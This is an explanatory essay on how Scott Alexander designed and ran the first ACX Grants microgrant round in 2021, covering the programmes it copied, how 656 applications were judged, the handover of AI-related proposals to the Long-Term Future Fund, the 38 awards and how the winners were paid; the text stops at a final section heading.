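# The first round of ACX Grants: how Scott Alexander designed and ran a small-grants programme in 2021

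## The programmes it copied and the call of November 2021

ACX Grants is a programme of small grants for charitable, scientific and political projects. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, started it in November 2021 with $250,000 of his own money and an application form on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX). He received 656 applications, and other donors added more than a million dollars. At the end of December he announced 38 awards. Grants like these are called microgrants. A person or small team sends in a short application and, if it succeeds, usually gets between $1,000 and $100,000 with few conditions. Alexander ran further rounds in 2024 and 2025.

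Astral Codex Ten is the successor to Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, and appears on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters. Its subjects include reasoning, science, psychiatry, medicine, ethics, AI, economics and politics, according to *ACX Grants 2024*, a page by Manifund, the charity that handled a later round. Its readers supplied applicants, advisers and some of the money for the grants. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, a February 2022 essay on how the round had gone, Alexander mentions that many readers are venture capitalists and that one regular commenter turned out to be a biology graduate student at Harvard.

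Alexander also supports effective altruism (EA), a movement that EA Funds' *About Effective Altruism Funds* describes as people using reason and evidence to do the most good they can. Its donors concentrate on global health, animal welfare and the risk of very large catastrophes, and they like to compare charities by how much good each dollar does. Alexander has pledged 10% of his income to such charities and kept that pledge separate from the grants.

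### The programmes before it

The call for applications came out on 11 November 2021. In *Apply for an ACX Grant*, Alexander (2021) wrote that his programme was no different from Fast Grants, Helium Grants and the grant rounds of EA Funds, and called it "total 100% plagiarism of them". He did not mention Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures, which Fast Grants grew out of. He did mention it in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, the post announcing the awards, where he also thanked Cowen for publicity, good advice and one piece of bad advice, that running the grants would be "great fun".

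Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution. He opened Emergent Ventures in September 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute based at the university. In Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), he asked applicants for a proposal of at most 1,500 words and winners for a report of a page or two about a year later. No committee would screen applications, because Cowen wanted the "crazy" ideas to reach his desk. He told donors they could think of the programme as a bet on his judgment. He described his working method in Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*. He worked with a pen and piles of printed applications in his house, and consulted referees when it made sense before making the decision himself. By May 2019 the median grant was between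 $10,000 and $25,000, and Cowen put the formal overhead at "literally zero" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019).

Blake Masters, president of the Thiel Foundation, an early backer of Cowen's programme, argued in George Mason University's *Mercatus Center Launches Emergent Ventures* (2018) that unproven ideas worth funding get missed because academics and venture capitalists both avoid risk, academics because they want the esteem of their peers and venture capitalists because they want reliable profits. Cowen told the Mercatus Center that he did not expect to make ten times as many grants, since each one needed his own attention, and that he would rather see other public intellectuals copy him. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy he wanted a dozen or twenty imitators. At the launch he had asked readers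 to spread the word, but he later said in answers to a questionnaire that he deliberately did not advertise, for fear of a flood of applications, and that rejected applicants got no feedback because there were too many of them.

Fast Grants applied the same approach to a single emergency. In March 2020, as the first American lockdowns began, Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, found that leading virologists could not get money quickly for work on COVID-19. In early April they decided to fund some of this work themselves, and they launched the programme about ten days after having the idea. They described it with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), published on the site of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Scientists could fill in the application form in less than half an hour. The first decisions went out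 within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. Grants ran from $10,000 to $500,000, according to the Mercatus Center. Over 2020 the organisers raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, with overhead below 3%.

Two features of Fast Grants made this speed possible. First, it accepted only scientists who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19, so much of the sorting took place before anyone applied. Second, it had 20 reviewers, mostly early in their careers, who each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours. At least three of them read every application that won money, but it needed only one or two enthusiastic reviewers to succeed. The organisers had expected a few hundred applications and got 4,000 serious ones in the first week.

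They reported learning mostly about how badly the existing system worked. In their survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time applying for money. People who have just received a grant are likely to answer such questions favourably, and the organisers discounted the first figure, thinking it quite possible that most recipients would have found funds eventually. They estimated that some important work had come perhaps six months sooner. They had expected to be most useful outside the famous universities, and were surprised that a large fraction of the grants went to scientists at the top twenty.

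Helium Grants was far smaller and closer in spirit to a blogger's project. The writer Nadia Asparouhova, then known as Nadia Eghbal, ran it alone for two years with a web form and online payment services. She formed no legal entity and treated each grant as a personal gift. In *Advice on starting a microgrant program*, she reports about 4,000 applications and nearly $40,000 paid to 26 people, an acceptance rate below 1% and an average grant of about $1,500. Other people funded most of the grants. These sponsors found her through the website, and about half of them picked their own grantee from applications she shared with them.

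Asparouhova began by offering money for whatever people could not stop thinking about, and came to regret it. She admits in *Seed stage philanthropy* that there were things she was never going to fund, so inviting everybody was unfair to some applicants and made her decisions harder. She advised others to say early and specifically what kind of work they wanted. Many applicants also told her that the validation mattered more to them than the money.

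EA Funds is the most institutional of the four. Donors can delegate their giving to its funds, each of which has its own managers. For 2021 it set application deadlines in March, June and October for three of the funds and promised decisions 26 days after each. It had also lowered its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000. According to its *May 2021* (2021) report, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which works on global catastrophic risks, had made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 since the previous November. Several managers scored applications, and they published their reasoning at length, including their doubts. They also referred two applications to private donors. By the time of Alexander's call, however, EA Funds had partly dropped the application rounds he was copying. In June 2021 it had opened two of the funds, including the LTFF, to applications at any time, and it aimed to decide most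 applications to them within 21 days.

### What the call offered

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the grants he planned to those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, but with much less money and prestige and minimal paperwork. The $250,000 came partly from blog subscriptions, partly from unsolicited gifts from rich patrons and, according to the blog's results post, partly from someone who had paid an unexpectedly large amount for an NFT, a tradable digital token, of one of his posts. He hoped other people would add money, but he wanted to make at least a couple of grants from the sum he was sure of, so he was unlikely to fund a project that cost more than about $100,000.

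The form would take about fifteen minutes to complete. Alexander would read it, talk to people whose opinions he valued, and perhaps email the leading candidates or arrange a short call. He promised that the whole process should take an applicant no more than an hour or two. Applications would close in two weeks, and he would announce winners two to four weeks after that. Teams could apply, and applicants did not have to be academics or have a record of successful projects. This differed sharply from Fast Grants, which could safely use a short form partly because only heads of research programmes could apply.

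Tax was the only complicated term. Alexander expected to owe gift tax himself and thought winners would owe nothing, though he told them to check. Some foundations were willing to help, but he could not legally give them his money and also influence how they spent it. He therefore planned for each side to decide separately, then compare their decisions and split the cost in some legally permissible way.

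The form also had two boxes that an applicant could tick:

- **ACX Grants +** gave Alexander permission to forward the application privately to non-profits and rich people he knew, where he thought the project was a good match for them.
- **ACX Grants ++** gave him permission to publish a description of the project on the blog, with contact details, so that any reader who liked it could fund it.

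Both options were also open to projects too expensive for Alexander to fund. The private option had precedents in two of the programmes he used as models. Sponsors chose from Eghbal's applications, and the LTFF made referrals to private donors. Publishing applications for all his readers to browse was bolder, and none of the founders' accounts describes anything like it.

Alexander's aims were very broad, covering global poverty and health, mental health, animal welfare and climate change; new technologies and ideas that might benefit society, even very speculative ones; and preparation for disruptive events such as pandemics or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He also wanted to improve the academic, governmental and decision-making institutions that deal with these problems. Basic research and awareness-raising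 counted if they could eventually contribute to any of these aims. He would consider career grants, but tentatively and with a high bar. Applicants had to show that their career would be really great for the world and that they would struggle to build it without the money. He thought he was most likely to approve someone from a developing country with few of the usual ways to get started.

Alexander wrote that he would mostly approach the applications from an effective altruist framework, but that he was "not wedded to calculating things out exactly", which he considered impossible anyway. He used the words "apply anyway" three times in the call, addressing people whose projects fell outside his list, outside traditional effective altruism, or above his price limit. This is close to the unrestricted invitation that Eghbal had tried and advised against, but there is a reason for it if the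 purpose of a call is to hear about projects that nobody would have thought to list.

### The charity angel investor

In the call, Alexander acknowledged that effective altruists are supposed to give to the most effective charity they can find, and that giving money to readers of a blog does not look like that. He answered that some effective altruist organisations suggest that people who are rich, but not billionaires, might act as "angel investors" for charity. In business, angel investors put their own money into companies too young for venture capital funds. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the case at greater length later that month in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (Todd, 2021), where he recommended an open round "like the new ACX grants" to people who might give between $100,000 and $2 million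 a year.

The argument starts from the claim that governments and billionaires already fund the biggest and most obvious opportunities, so a smaller donor adds little there. That holds only if those opportunities are more or less fully funded, and Todd, who favours angel donors, does not believe they are. He estimated that about $50 billion was committed to effective altruism but that only about 1% of the available capital was being spent each year. Suppose a small donor gives $1,000 to a research centre that a large foundation also supports. Either the centre has $1,000 more, or the foundation gives it $1,000 less and spends the money on something else it considers about as good. In both cases the small donor does roughly as much good as the foundation's last $1,000. An angel donor therefore has to do better than someone who simply gives alongside a large foundation, which is a respectable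 option and takes almost no work. Alexander later included a similar comparison in his own call, reproduced in Manifund's *ACX Grants 2025*, which describes charities that hand out bed nets or cash as "hard to beat".

Fast Grants also challenges this premise, but for the opposite reason. Its organisers said they had funded easy opportunities that large institutions had missed. One example was Yale's saliva test for COVID-19, whose developers could not get timely funding from their own School of Public Health. A pandemic is a poor guide to ordinary years, but this is some evidence that large funders miss obvious projects as well as strange ones.

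The next claim is that large funders miss good projects that are too small or too "illegible", meaning hard for an outsider to recognise and measure. This assumes that funders overlooked these projects rather than rejected them. Todd gives reasons to believe it. A foundation's staff can know only so many people, and a small grant may not justify the hours it takes to investigate. Some recipients, such as political campaigns with a legal limit per donor, cannot accept large donations. But he also warns that the big funders do consider many small grants, and that many organisations have a funding gap because those funders turned them down. Adam Gleave, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described the same problem with doctoral students, saying that most of the good ones can find money elsewhere, so those who apply to him are disproportionately people whom others have rejected. EA Funds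 was also now considering grants of $1,000 at any time of year, so the gap was probably narrower in the causes that effective altruists cared about most.

Alexander then supposed that a small sum could either pay for a limited goal outright or produce early results that would persuade governments and billionaires to pay for the rest. In the second case, most of the value depends on larger funders noticing the results and having money left to spend. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay of February 2022 offers some evidence that they had funds to spare. Staff at large foundations had told him that they were shorter of good opportunities than of money. He found this "kind of mysterious" in a world so full of problems. His best guess was that the foundations set a high bar, fund everything above it and keep the remainder until something new clears it. If he was right, a small grant can lead to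 larger funding only if the project has a chance of reaching that bar.

For his last premise, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that his access to the blog's community gave him a unique opportunity. He predicted that the community included many good people with good projects who had not heard of the earlier programmes or had not taken part in them. This is the most original part of his case and the easiest to test, since he could look for such people among the applicants. It also explains the two boxes on the form. If the blog's advantage over a foundation was in finding projects, then passing a project on to a richer donor was worth as much as funding it.

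But the argument has no premise about judging projects, which is a different skill from finding them. Todd had advised would-be angels to pick one area and research it for a day or two each month. Alexander had invited applications in every field from animal welfare to speculative technology and promised to answer within weeks. He said he would assess them by consulting "smart people who seem like they might have good opinions".

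## Judging 656 applications in five weeks

Applications closed around 25 November 2021 and Alexander announced the awards on 28 December, so he had just under five weeks to judge the 656 applications. About 500 of the applicants had agreed to let him publish their proposals. In the results post on Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that those 500 proposals ran to about 1,500 pages. At three pages each, all 656 would come to roughly 2,000 pages.

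A form that takes fifteen minutes to fill in saves applicants time, but it leaves the judge to find out whatever they did not write down. Spending fifteen minutes reading each of the 656 applications would have taken one person 164 hours, or four full working weeks. The LTFF's managers together received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, the fund would have taken almost nineteen months to receive as many applications as Alexander did in two weeks.

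Alexander wrote in his February essay on Astral Codex Ten that many of the applications were bad. Some applicants used nearly all their space to explain why an obviously bad thing was bad, then added a sentence or two about their solution. Several wanted someone else to found the charity they were describing. But hopeless applications take little time to reject. A reader who had judged grants elsewhere commented on the essay, guessing that about half of all applications have no chance and about 5% are so good that rejecting any of them is painful. On those proportions, Alexander would still have had about 330 applications to consider, including about 33 outstanding ones.

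Another commenter suggested charging perhaps $20 to apply, but conceded that a fee might deter some good applicants. It would have raised at most $13,120. It would also have been hardest on people in poor countries, who Alexander had said were most likely to get a career grant, and it would have deterred casual applicants more than deluded ones. A commenter who worked in grants made the better suggestion of asking several specific questions, each with a word limit, and requiring an itemised budget. That would have made the form longer but exposed empty plans sooner.

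The applications covered a wide range of subjects, which no form could have narrowed. *ACX Grants ++*, the post where Alexander began publishing the proposals he had not fully funded, includes a request for $10,000 to measure the acoustics of sites where Demosthenes, Henry V and Lincoln gave speeches. Another applicant needs several hundred thousand dollars for a mould to make solar lenses, and a third wants to help doctors choose between conflicting reviews of the medical literature. Alexander admitted that some of these projects "deserve more attention than I was able to give them".

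Larger funders usually deal with this by sifting applications in stages. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of a research fund. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants write full proposals, and then brought in expert reviewers and a moderation board. The round ended with 60 grants. Alexander had promised to take up no more than an hour or two of anyone's time, so he could not ask for a second full proposal. He sent follow-up questions instead, often with short deadlines.

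### Two projects at $60,000

Alexander had expected to be fairly good at judging applications because he had spent years around people who compare charities for a living. On Astral Codex Ten, he explained what went wrong using two applications that each asked for $60,000. One was to run computer simulations of possible antibiotics, and the other was for a professor to study why some cultures developed more equal gender norms than others.

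The usual effective altruist method is to estimate a project's expected value by multiplying the good it would do by its chance of success. For the antibiotics, Alexander found estimates of annual deaths from resistant infections of 30,000, 500,000 and a million. The chance of finding a drug was harder to estimate, and he could not tell whether it was 10%, 1% or 0.00001%. He also did not know whether better laboratories had already tried, or how quickly bacteria would become resistant to a new drug.

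The result depends almost entirely on that guess. If a new drug would prevent 5,000 deaths, the grant saves 500 lives in expectation at a 10% chance of success, and 0.0005 at a 0.00001% chance. Alexander could imagine an informed person making either guess. His benchmark was the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell thought could save a life for about $5,000, so the same $60,000 would save about twelve people there. The simulations would need a chance of success above 0.24% to save more lives than malaria nets.

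The gender study was harder still to judge. For it to be worth funding, the professor had to discover something a government or charity could act on, somebody had to listen, and the intervention had to avoid provoking a backlash. Alexander had no figures for any of these steps, and even with them he would have had to weigh deaths against inequality. He thought careful research might help, but he did not have time to do it properly for the antibiotics, let alone for 656 proposals.

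The sums people asked for did little to help Alexander compare their projects. Many applicants asked for something near his stated limit, whether they needed more or expected him to bargain them down. He recognised that a dozen projects were unlikely to be equally good uses of $50,000 and that one might be ten or a hundred times better than another. He eventually gave two applicants the $60,000 they wanted.

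### The evaluators

Alexander recruited evaluators who knew more than he did. Effective altruist organisations lent him experts in global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future, and he found experts in forecasting and the study of science through people he knew. In the results post on Astral Codex Ten, he thanked one evaluator each for animals, forecasting, science and progress, global health and development, and politics, and five for biology. Some worked for free and others for less than he thought they deserved. Alexander made all the final decisions.

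Alexander had no ready source of biologists, so he assembled a committee of an ex-girlfriend in the biotechnology industry, two of her friends, a regular commenter on the blog and a woman he had once met at a party. One of the friends turned out to have experience making biology grants. The woman from the party sent detailed comments, including a warning that a laboratory in Kazakhstan had already investigated a problem. He admitted that he had been lucky. The call for the third round, *apply for an acx grant 2025* (2025), has a public form for volunteer evaluators, so he had to rely less on luck.

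Alexander published one piece of data about how well the evaluation worked. The five biologists' ratings correlated with one another at r = 0.55, while his uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at r = 0.15. The correlation coefficient r is 1 if two sets of ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is about 30% for two of the biologists and about 2% for Alexander and a biologist.

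He did not explain how he got a single correlation for five biologists, but 0.55 is presumably the average over the ten possible pairs. If so, we can estimate the reliability of the committee's average rating with the standard formula kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. This gives 2.75 / 3.2, or 0.86, which is good for a group assembled in this way. It means that a second committee of five similar biologists, rating the same applications independently, should have produced averages that correlated with the first committee's at about that level. But the other fields had only one named evaluator each. If experts there agreed about as much as the biologists did, a project's rating depended heavily on which expert read it.

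Alexander wrote that the figures made him much more confident he was "picking up something real". They do show that the biologists saw something in the applications that he did not, but it may not have been a project's chance of doing good. People with the same training can share the same mistakes, and three of the five came from one circle of friends. They may have been responding to clear writing or to a fashionable technique. Alexander's own figure may be low because he was rating how much a project mattered while they rated whether the science would work. To measure accuracy, someone would have to compare the ratings with what the projects later achieved, including the ones he rejected.

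One commenter thought Alexander should have trusted his own rough guesses, because a committee of experts would tend to choose what existing funders already choose. That worry is fair, since the programme was meant to find what others miss. The correlation of 0.15 shows that his guesses would have produced a very different list, but it isn't evidence that the list would have been better.

Three proposals received the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest possible from another. Some of the disagreements were scientific, and others were about dual use, the possibility that the same work could help or harm people. Alexander described cases where one evaluator was excited about all the things an idea would let people do with viruses, and another pointed out that these included bioterrorism.

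Averaging the scores works poorly in such a case because it turns a warning about weapons into a mediocre score. Fast Grants had funded applications on the enthusiasm of one or two reviewers. That rule is sensible when the sceptics merely expect a project to fail, since the worst outcome is wasted money, but it is a bad one when they expect the project to succeed and do damage. Alexander turned some applicants down because of this risk.

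Another reader proposed a lottery. Alexander would decide only which projects he would be very happy to fund, then draw the winners at random, which would be simpler and carry no stigma for the losers. This would not have saved him much reading, since somebody still had to decide which projects were good enough to enter. If some projects are ten or more times as valuable as others, even an imperfect ranking should also do better than chance. A lottery makes more sense for near-ties, particularly in fields where he had only one evaluator's rating.

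### The investor's question

The biology committee recommended one project whose science it considered sound. When Alexander mentioned it to his friend Misha Gurevich, Gurevich asked why the team needed money from a blogger. A start-up incubator known for funding its teams well had backed them a few years before. An impressive executive who appeared in the older reports was missing from the recent ones. Gurevich thought the simplest explanation was that something had gone wrong and the incubator had lost confidence.

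Gurevich, an angel investor, told Alexander that checks like these were standard practice in his field. This astonished Alexander, who had been reviewing ideas and had hardly considered whether the people behind them could still carry them out. Gurevich's evidence was circumstantial, since executives leave for many reasons, but a biologist reading the proposal would never have come across it. Alexander persuaded him to join the evaluators and gave him as many applications as he would read. Gurevich was also one of the outside donors, so he had a reason to be careful, and he had more influence than the donors who only sent money.

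A commenter took this thinking further and argued that grants of this size really go to a person, whatever the cause, so Alexander should have asked every applicant for proof that they had already made or finished something. This would have caught the people who expected someone else to do the work. But the call had promised to consider people without a record of success, and judging past work in a technical field also takes an expert. Proof of past work also doesn't help to choose between two capable people with different aims, or to deal with a dangerous project, where competence makes matters worse.

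Some of the experienced reviewers took suspicion of applicants much further than Gurevich had. According to Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, they reasoned that anyone clever enough to attempt the project must know of a certain other funder that suited it better, and so must have applied there and be using ACX Grants as a backup. Such applicants would need Alexander's money only if the other funder refused them, and a refusal would be strong evidence against them. The reviewers concluded that he should reject them now, however good they looked.

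Alexander had no idea whether this reasoning was right, but in some marginal cases it stopped him from funding a project. It is hard to reconcile with his hope of finding good people who had not heard of the other funders, since it assumes there are none. It also assumes that the other funder judges applications on their merits. If that funder reasons the same way about Alexander, each rejects the project because of what it expects the other to do.

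### Credentials and other people's approval

Alexander disliked judging people by their credentials but came to understand the temptation. On Astral Codex Ten, he compared himself to a manager choosing between two engineers whose specialities he has never heard of. The manager picks the one with the Harvard degree, who is at least unlikely to be lying about having basic computer knowledge.

Credentials could also mislead Alexander. One biology applicant listed George Church, a famous Harvard geneticist, as an adviser, and Alexander wondered why such a project needed his money. Then two more applications arrived with Church's name on them. A member of the biology committee who had worked for Church explained that Church had a great many students and found it hard to say no. Church's name on an application therefore meant much less than an outsider would suppose. Alexander still mentioned Church's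 advice when he announced a grant to one start-up.

Alexander was just as tempted to rely on other funders' approval. Some applicants told him that Patrick Collison had given them part of their budget and wanted them to raise the rest elsewhere, to show that they had wider support. Alexander tried to assess them independently, because Collison's condition would otherwise have been pointless, but he admitted that Collison's name moved them to the top of the pile. Others asked him for any sum, so that they could tell richer donors he supported them. This alarmed him, because his guess might then influence where far more money went than he had to give.

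In what economists call an information cascade, the first funder approves a project after investigating it, the second approves partly because the first did, and the third is impressed by two approvals, although only one funder has looked closely. Alexander put extra work into some grants to avoid approving a project without enough investigation of his own, and he used his essay to warn other funders against relying on him. He also hoped that a large foundation would one day give millions to a charity it had discovered through him. His influence would do no harm in that case if the foundation treated his grant as a reason to look and then made its own assessment.

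When Alexander had neither a credential nor another funder to go by, he relied on prejudice. He assumed that no new social network would displace Facebook and that nobody would ever use software for mapping arguments, and he joked about deducting a point for each use of the word "blockchain". Such rules are usually right, but a donor who follows them, and otherwise backs prestigious people whom other prestigious people like, will fund much the same projects as everyone else. Alexander saw this, but he also saw that if every funder tries to be original, nobody funds the obviously good teams.

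Alexander drew applicants and advisers from his own circle, which also led to conflicts of interest. One application came from someone he had recently been on a couple of dates with. He wrote to say that he could not evaluate it because they were dating, and the applicant replied that they did not think the two of them were still dating. Another applicant, the founder of a small scientific journal, had praised Alexander's reader surveys in print, so Alexander left that decision mostly to an outside reviewer. He had doubts about a project by a frequent guest writer on his blog, but funded it because he trusted the writer.

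Expert evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, or develop them later. One grant went to a company trying to make egg cells from ordinary cells. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, Alexander reports that the only evaluator he trusted to understand its progress had since started a competitor. Some of these difficulties are inherent in the format. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, he received 654 applications that year, two fewer than in 2021, and still turned some down because of conflicts of interest or because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth.

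### The applications he handed over

Alexander did not judge most of the applications about AI because grants are fungible. As in Todd's example of the research centre, one donor's money may only replace another's. At the end of 2021 there was plenty of money for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He expected the foundation Open Philanthropy and several billionaires to compete to fund any really good charity in the field. If a charity applied to him, it had been turned down by the big funders, had not heard of them, or wanted him as a backup.

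Suppose an AI project and a global poverty project each need $50,000 and would do equal good, and the LTFF will pay for the AI project if Alexander does not. If he funds the AI project, the poverty project gets nothing and the LTFF has $50,000 left for its next-best application. If he funds the poverty project, both go ahead. He concluded that he should fund the poverty project and ask the LTFF to fund the AI project. This works only if the LTFF does so, and he worried that good proposals might get lost in the handover.

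The LTFF removed much of that doubt by approaching Alexander first and offering to fund every good AI-related proposal he received. Another donor, whom Alexander did not name, then offered to fund the ones the LTFF did not want. That gave applicants a second chance, but it also weakened the selection, since rejection by the LTFF's specialists now made a project eligible for the other donor's money. Alexander passed on applications connected with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, as well as those on AI, "without considering them further". Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who had helped him organise the round, took over the AI applications with Asya Bergal and the rest of the LTFF team.

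The fund could afford the offer. *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on grants paid in the second half of 2021, records $2.08 million for 34 grantees and $4 million in new money at the end of the year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. The fund had accepted 54% of applications, excluding those it dismissed at first sight.

It is unclear how many of Alexander's applicants the LTFF funded. It had made no decisions about them by 28 December, so any grants should appear among the 327 that Bergal and colleagues report for January 2022 to April 2023. Their list gives the purpose, amount and month of each grant, and most recipients' names, but not how each application reached the fund. Six of the grants, totalling about $160,000, date from January 2022, and all but one or two of those are plainly for work on AI. Some may have begun as ACX applications, but the fund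 was also receiving dozens of applications a month directly.

The two funders overlapped closely in the case of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. Alexander kept the project for his own grants and awarded it $20,000, but within about two months, in February 2022, the LTFF also gave its founders $200,000. Linchuan Zhang, who assessed the application for the fund, based the recommendation on the quality of the team and good reports from early users.

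His assumption that AI projects could easily find money elsewhere held for about a year. At the end of 2022 the LTFF had less money and raised its standard for grants. Bergal and her colleagues estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

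## The awards, the money and Alexander's verdict in early 2022

The 38 awards Alexander listed on Astral Codex Ten funded 5.8% of the applications. They ranged from $1,000 to $150,000, with a median of $40,000. The five largest made up a third of the money and the ten smallest made up 4%. He did not sort his list by field, so the grouping below is approximate, and some projects could fit in more than one row.

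| Field | Awards | Total | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and neuroscience | 8 | $385,000 | $100,000, gene editing of tissues |
| Global health and development | 4 | $315,000 | $150,000, a deworming drug |
| Pandemics, pathogens and other catastrophes | 5 | $272,500 | $100,000 each, a biosecurity centre and open-source vaccines |
| Scientific institutions and drug regulation | 5 | $271,000 | $100,000, software for assessing trial designs |
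| Politics and economic policy | 5 | $215,000 | $90,000, an Australian lobbyist |
| Animal welfare | 1 | $72,000 | $72,000, lawsuits against factory farms |
| Forecasting | 4 | $40,000 | $20,000, Manifold Markets |
| Education | 1 | $40,000 | $40,000, tutoring software |
| Study and careers | 3 | $20,000 | $10,000, a break before a doctorate |
| Environment | 2 | $18,000 | $17,000, beetles that digest plastic |
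| **All** | **38** | **$1,648,500** | |

Medicine and biology received the most money, about $778,000 or 47% of the total, counting the deworming drug and the four projects on pandemics and pathogens. Having five biologists among the evaluators may have helped, since Alexander wrote that he had turned down some projects because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them.

Alexander funded nearly every aim in the call, though animal welfare and climate policy got only one award each. AI safety got none because the LTFF had taken those applications. The most closely related awards went to tutoring software that kept a human teacher involved and to a computer scientist interested in threats to humanity's survival. Alexander had promised a high bar for career grants, and he made only three small ones, all to students. His descriptions of them don't mention anyone from a developing country,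 though he had said he was most likely to approve such applicants.

### Some of the winners, and what readers said about them

The $150,000 award went to a group developing oxfendazole, a drug against parasitic worms that may replace the two standard ones. Several hundred million children have worm infections, and GiveWell already endorsed deworming. The drug had done well in early studies, and the group wanted to continue towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Most evaluators thought it was the most promising application. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that, after making his other choices, he dropped the five or six weakest grants, which he had picked mainly to feel that he supported many causes, and gave their money to oxfendazole. The same reasoning could have justified dropping the next five or six, but he stopped because he did not know which of the remaining causes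 was better, or how much more good each project would do with more money.

Manifold's founders wanted to let anyone post a forecasting question, however subjective, and decide the answer themselves in return for a small cut of the trading. Alexander saw that someone could build a reputation for honesty this way and then cheat. One founder, Austin Chen, replied on Astral Codex Ten that the project had about a 70% chance of never existing without ACX Grants, though a delighted winner may overestimate such a figure. He and a co-founder had been online friends, and writing the application excited them so much that they built a prototype before they knew whether they had won. The call for applications therefore seems to have helped start the project before any grant was paid.

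The $90,000 award paid for a year of an experienced Australian political operative's time. He was on first-name terms with several federal politicians and wanted to promote effective altruism, by lobbying or by training others to lobby. Alexander admitted that he had "no idea what to do with him right now". One reader objected that a federal election was due within four months, when a political professional would have other priorities, and that the money's effect would be hard to measure. The reader suggested wider use of land value taxes as a definite goal. The grantee answered that he believed in doing good efficiently and that, as a professional, he intended to deliver results, which is a reason to expect effort but does not make the results easier to measure.

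A doctoral student received $5,000 to help him interview for professorships in computer science. Alexander reasoned that a movement benefits from having members in top universities and that this was a cheap way to get one there. Readers who knew the field said that universities pay candidates' travel costs. Alexander had already described the grant as covering travel and lost income beyond what universities pay, but it is hard to see how much $5,000 would add to a strong candidate's chances.

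Legal Impact for Chickens got $72,000 towards suing factory farms that break cruelty laws or "otherwise expose themselves to legal action". Some readers took the last phrase to mean nuisance suits, and one doubted that a private group could sue, since the state normally enforces such laws. Alexander replied that so many farms break the law that suing them could use up $72,000, or even $72 million, without any doubtful cases. He did not address whether a private group has the right to sue.

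The objection most relevant to the programme's design concerned Alice Evans, the professor who wanted $60,000 to study gender norms. The money was for a sabbatical and travel to help her write a book. Readers pointed out that she already had university posts and a publisher, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that Cowen had already given her money. If so, she was not someone other funders had missed. Another reader noticed that Alexander's reviewers had rejected applicants because a more suitable funder existed, and asked why the same logic did not apply to her. Alexander replied that her work dealt with matters such as forced marriage and bans on women owning property, that advisers had told him it was rigorous, and that he would not refuse to fund it just because he found some of her political comments annoying. These are good answers to the readers who disliked her politics, but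 they do not show that the book needed his money.

### Where the money came from

Alexander had planned to spend $250,000, and other donors added $1.3 million, for a total of $1.55 million. The only two donors who let him name them on Astral Codex Ten were Gurevich and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In his February essay, Alexander gave the amount raised as $1.5 million, presumably rounded, but the awards he listed add up to almost $100,000 more than $1.55 million.

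Late contributions probably explain the gap. Alexander wrote that the available sum was still changing, and that some winners would get more than his emails had said because a few funders had raised their contributions at the last minute. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, since even $1.35 million from outside donors would have made the total only $1.6 million. Either the donors finally gave more than the figure he reported, or he spent more of his own money than he had planned. He put the chance of having to reduce any awards at under 5%.

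By any of these figures, other people supplied about four-fifths of the money. This changed what Alexander could fund, since the oxfendazole award alone would have taken 60% of his original budget.

### Paying the winners

Alexander had trouble getting the money to the winners. PayPal charged 2–3%, which would have come to at least $1,000 on a $50,000 grant and between $33,000 and $49,000 on the whole list. Bank transfers cost less, but his bank capped them, sometimes below the size of a grant. Larger transfers could involve posting a form, visiting a branch or getting a special guarantee of his signature that he never fully understood. Sometimes the bank told him a winner's account did not exist. A British reader replied that banks in the United Kingdom would send up to £1 million on the same day for pence, so at least some of this trouble was peculiar to American banking.

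The Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to take over the payments. Outside donors made tax-deductible gifts through an EA Fund, and the EA Funds staff handled most of the financial work. But as a registered charity, the Centre was not supposed to fund politics, or things whose charitable purpose was hard to explain to the government, such as a researcher's time off to reconsider his career, so it asked Alexander to pay for those himself. The grants for the voting and climate campaigns, the lobbyist and an unnamed politician totalled $160,000, and the researcher's break cost another $10,000, so Alexander's own $250,000 would have covered them all.

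As Alexander had foreseen in the call, he could not both give the charity his money and choose its grants, so he kept his share separate. He told a reader on Astral Codex Ten that he would use it for whatever the EA Fund could not support, and for winners that were charities, where he could deduct the gift.

Another reader asked whether winners would be paid in instalments, with milestones and a final report. Alexander planned to give them all the money as soon as possible. He wrote that anyone who took the money and didn't do the work would have "successfully scammed" him, but he couldn't monitor 38 projects and had chosen people he trusted. In case a donor failed to pay, he told the winners that his promises were not legally binding until they had the money, and he had decided whose grant he would cancel.

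### What became of Grants + and Grants ++

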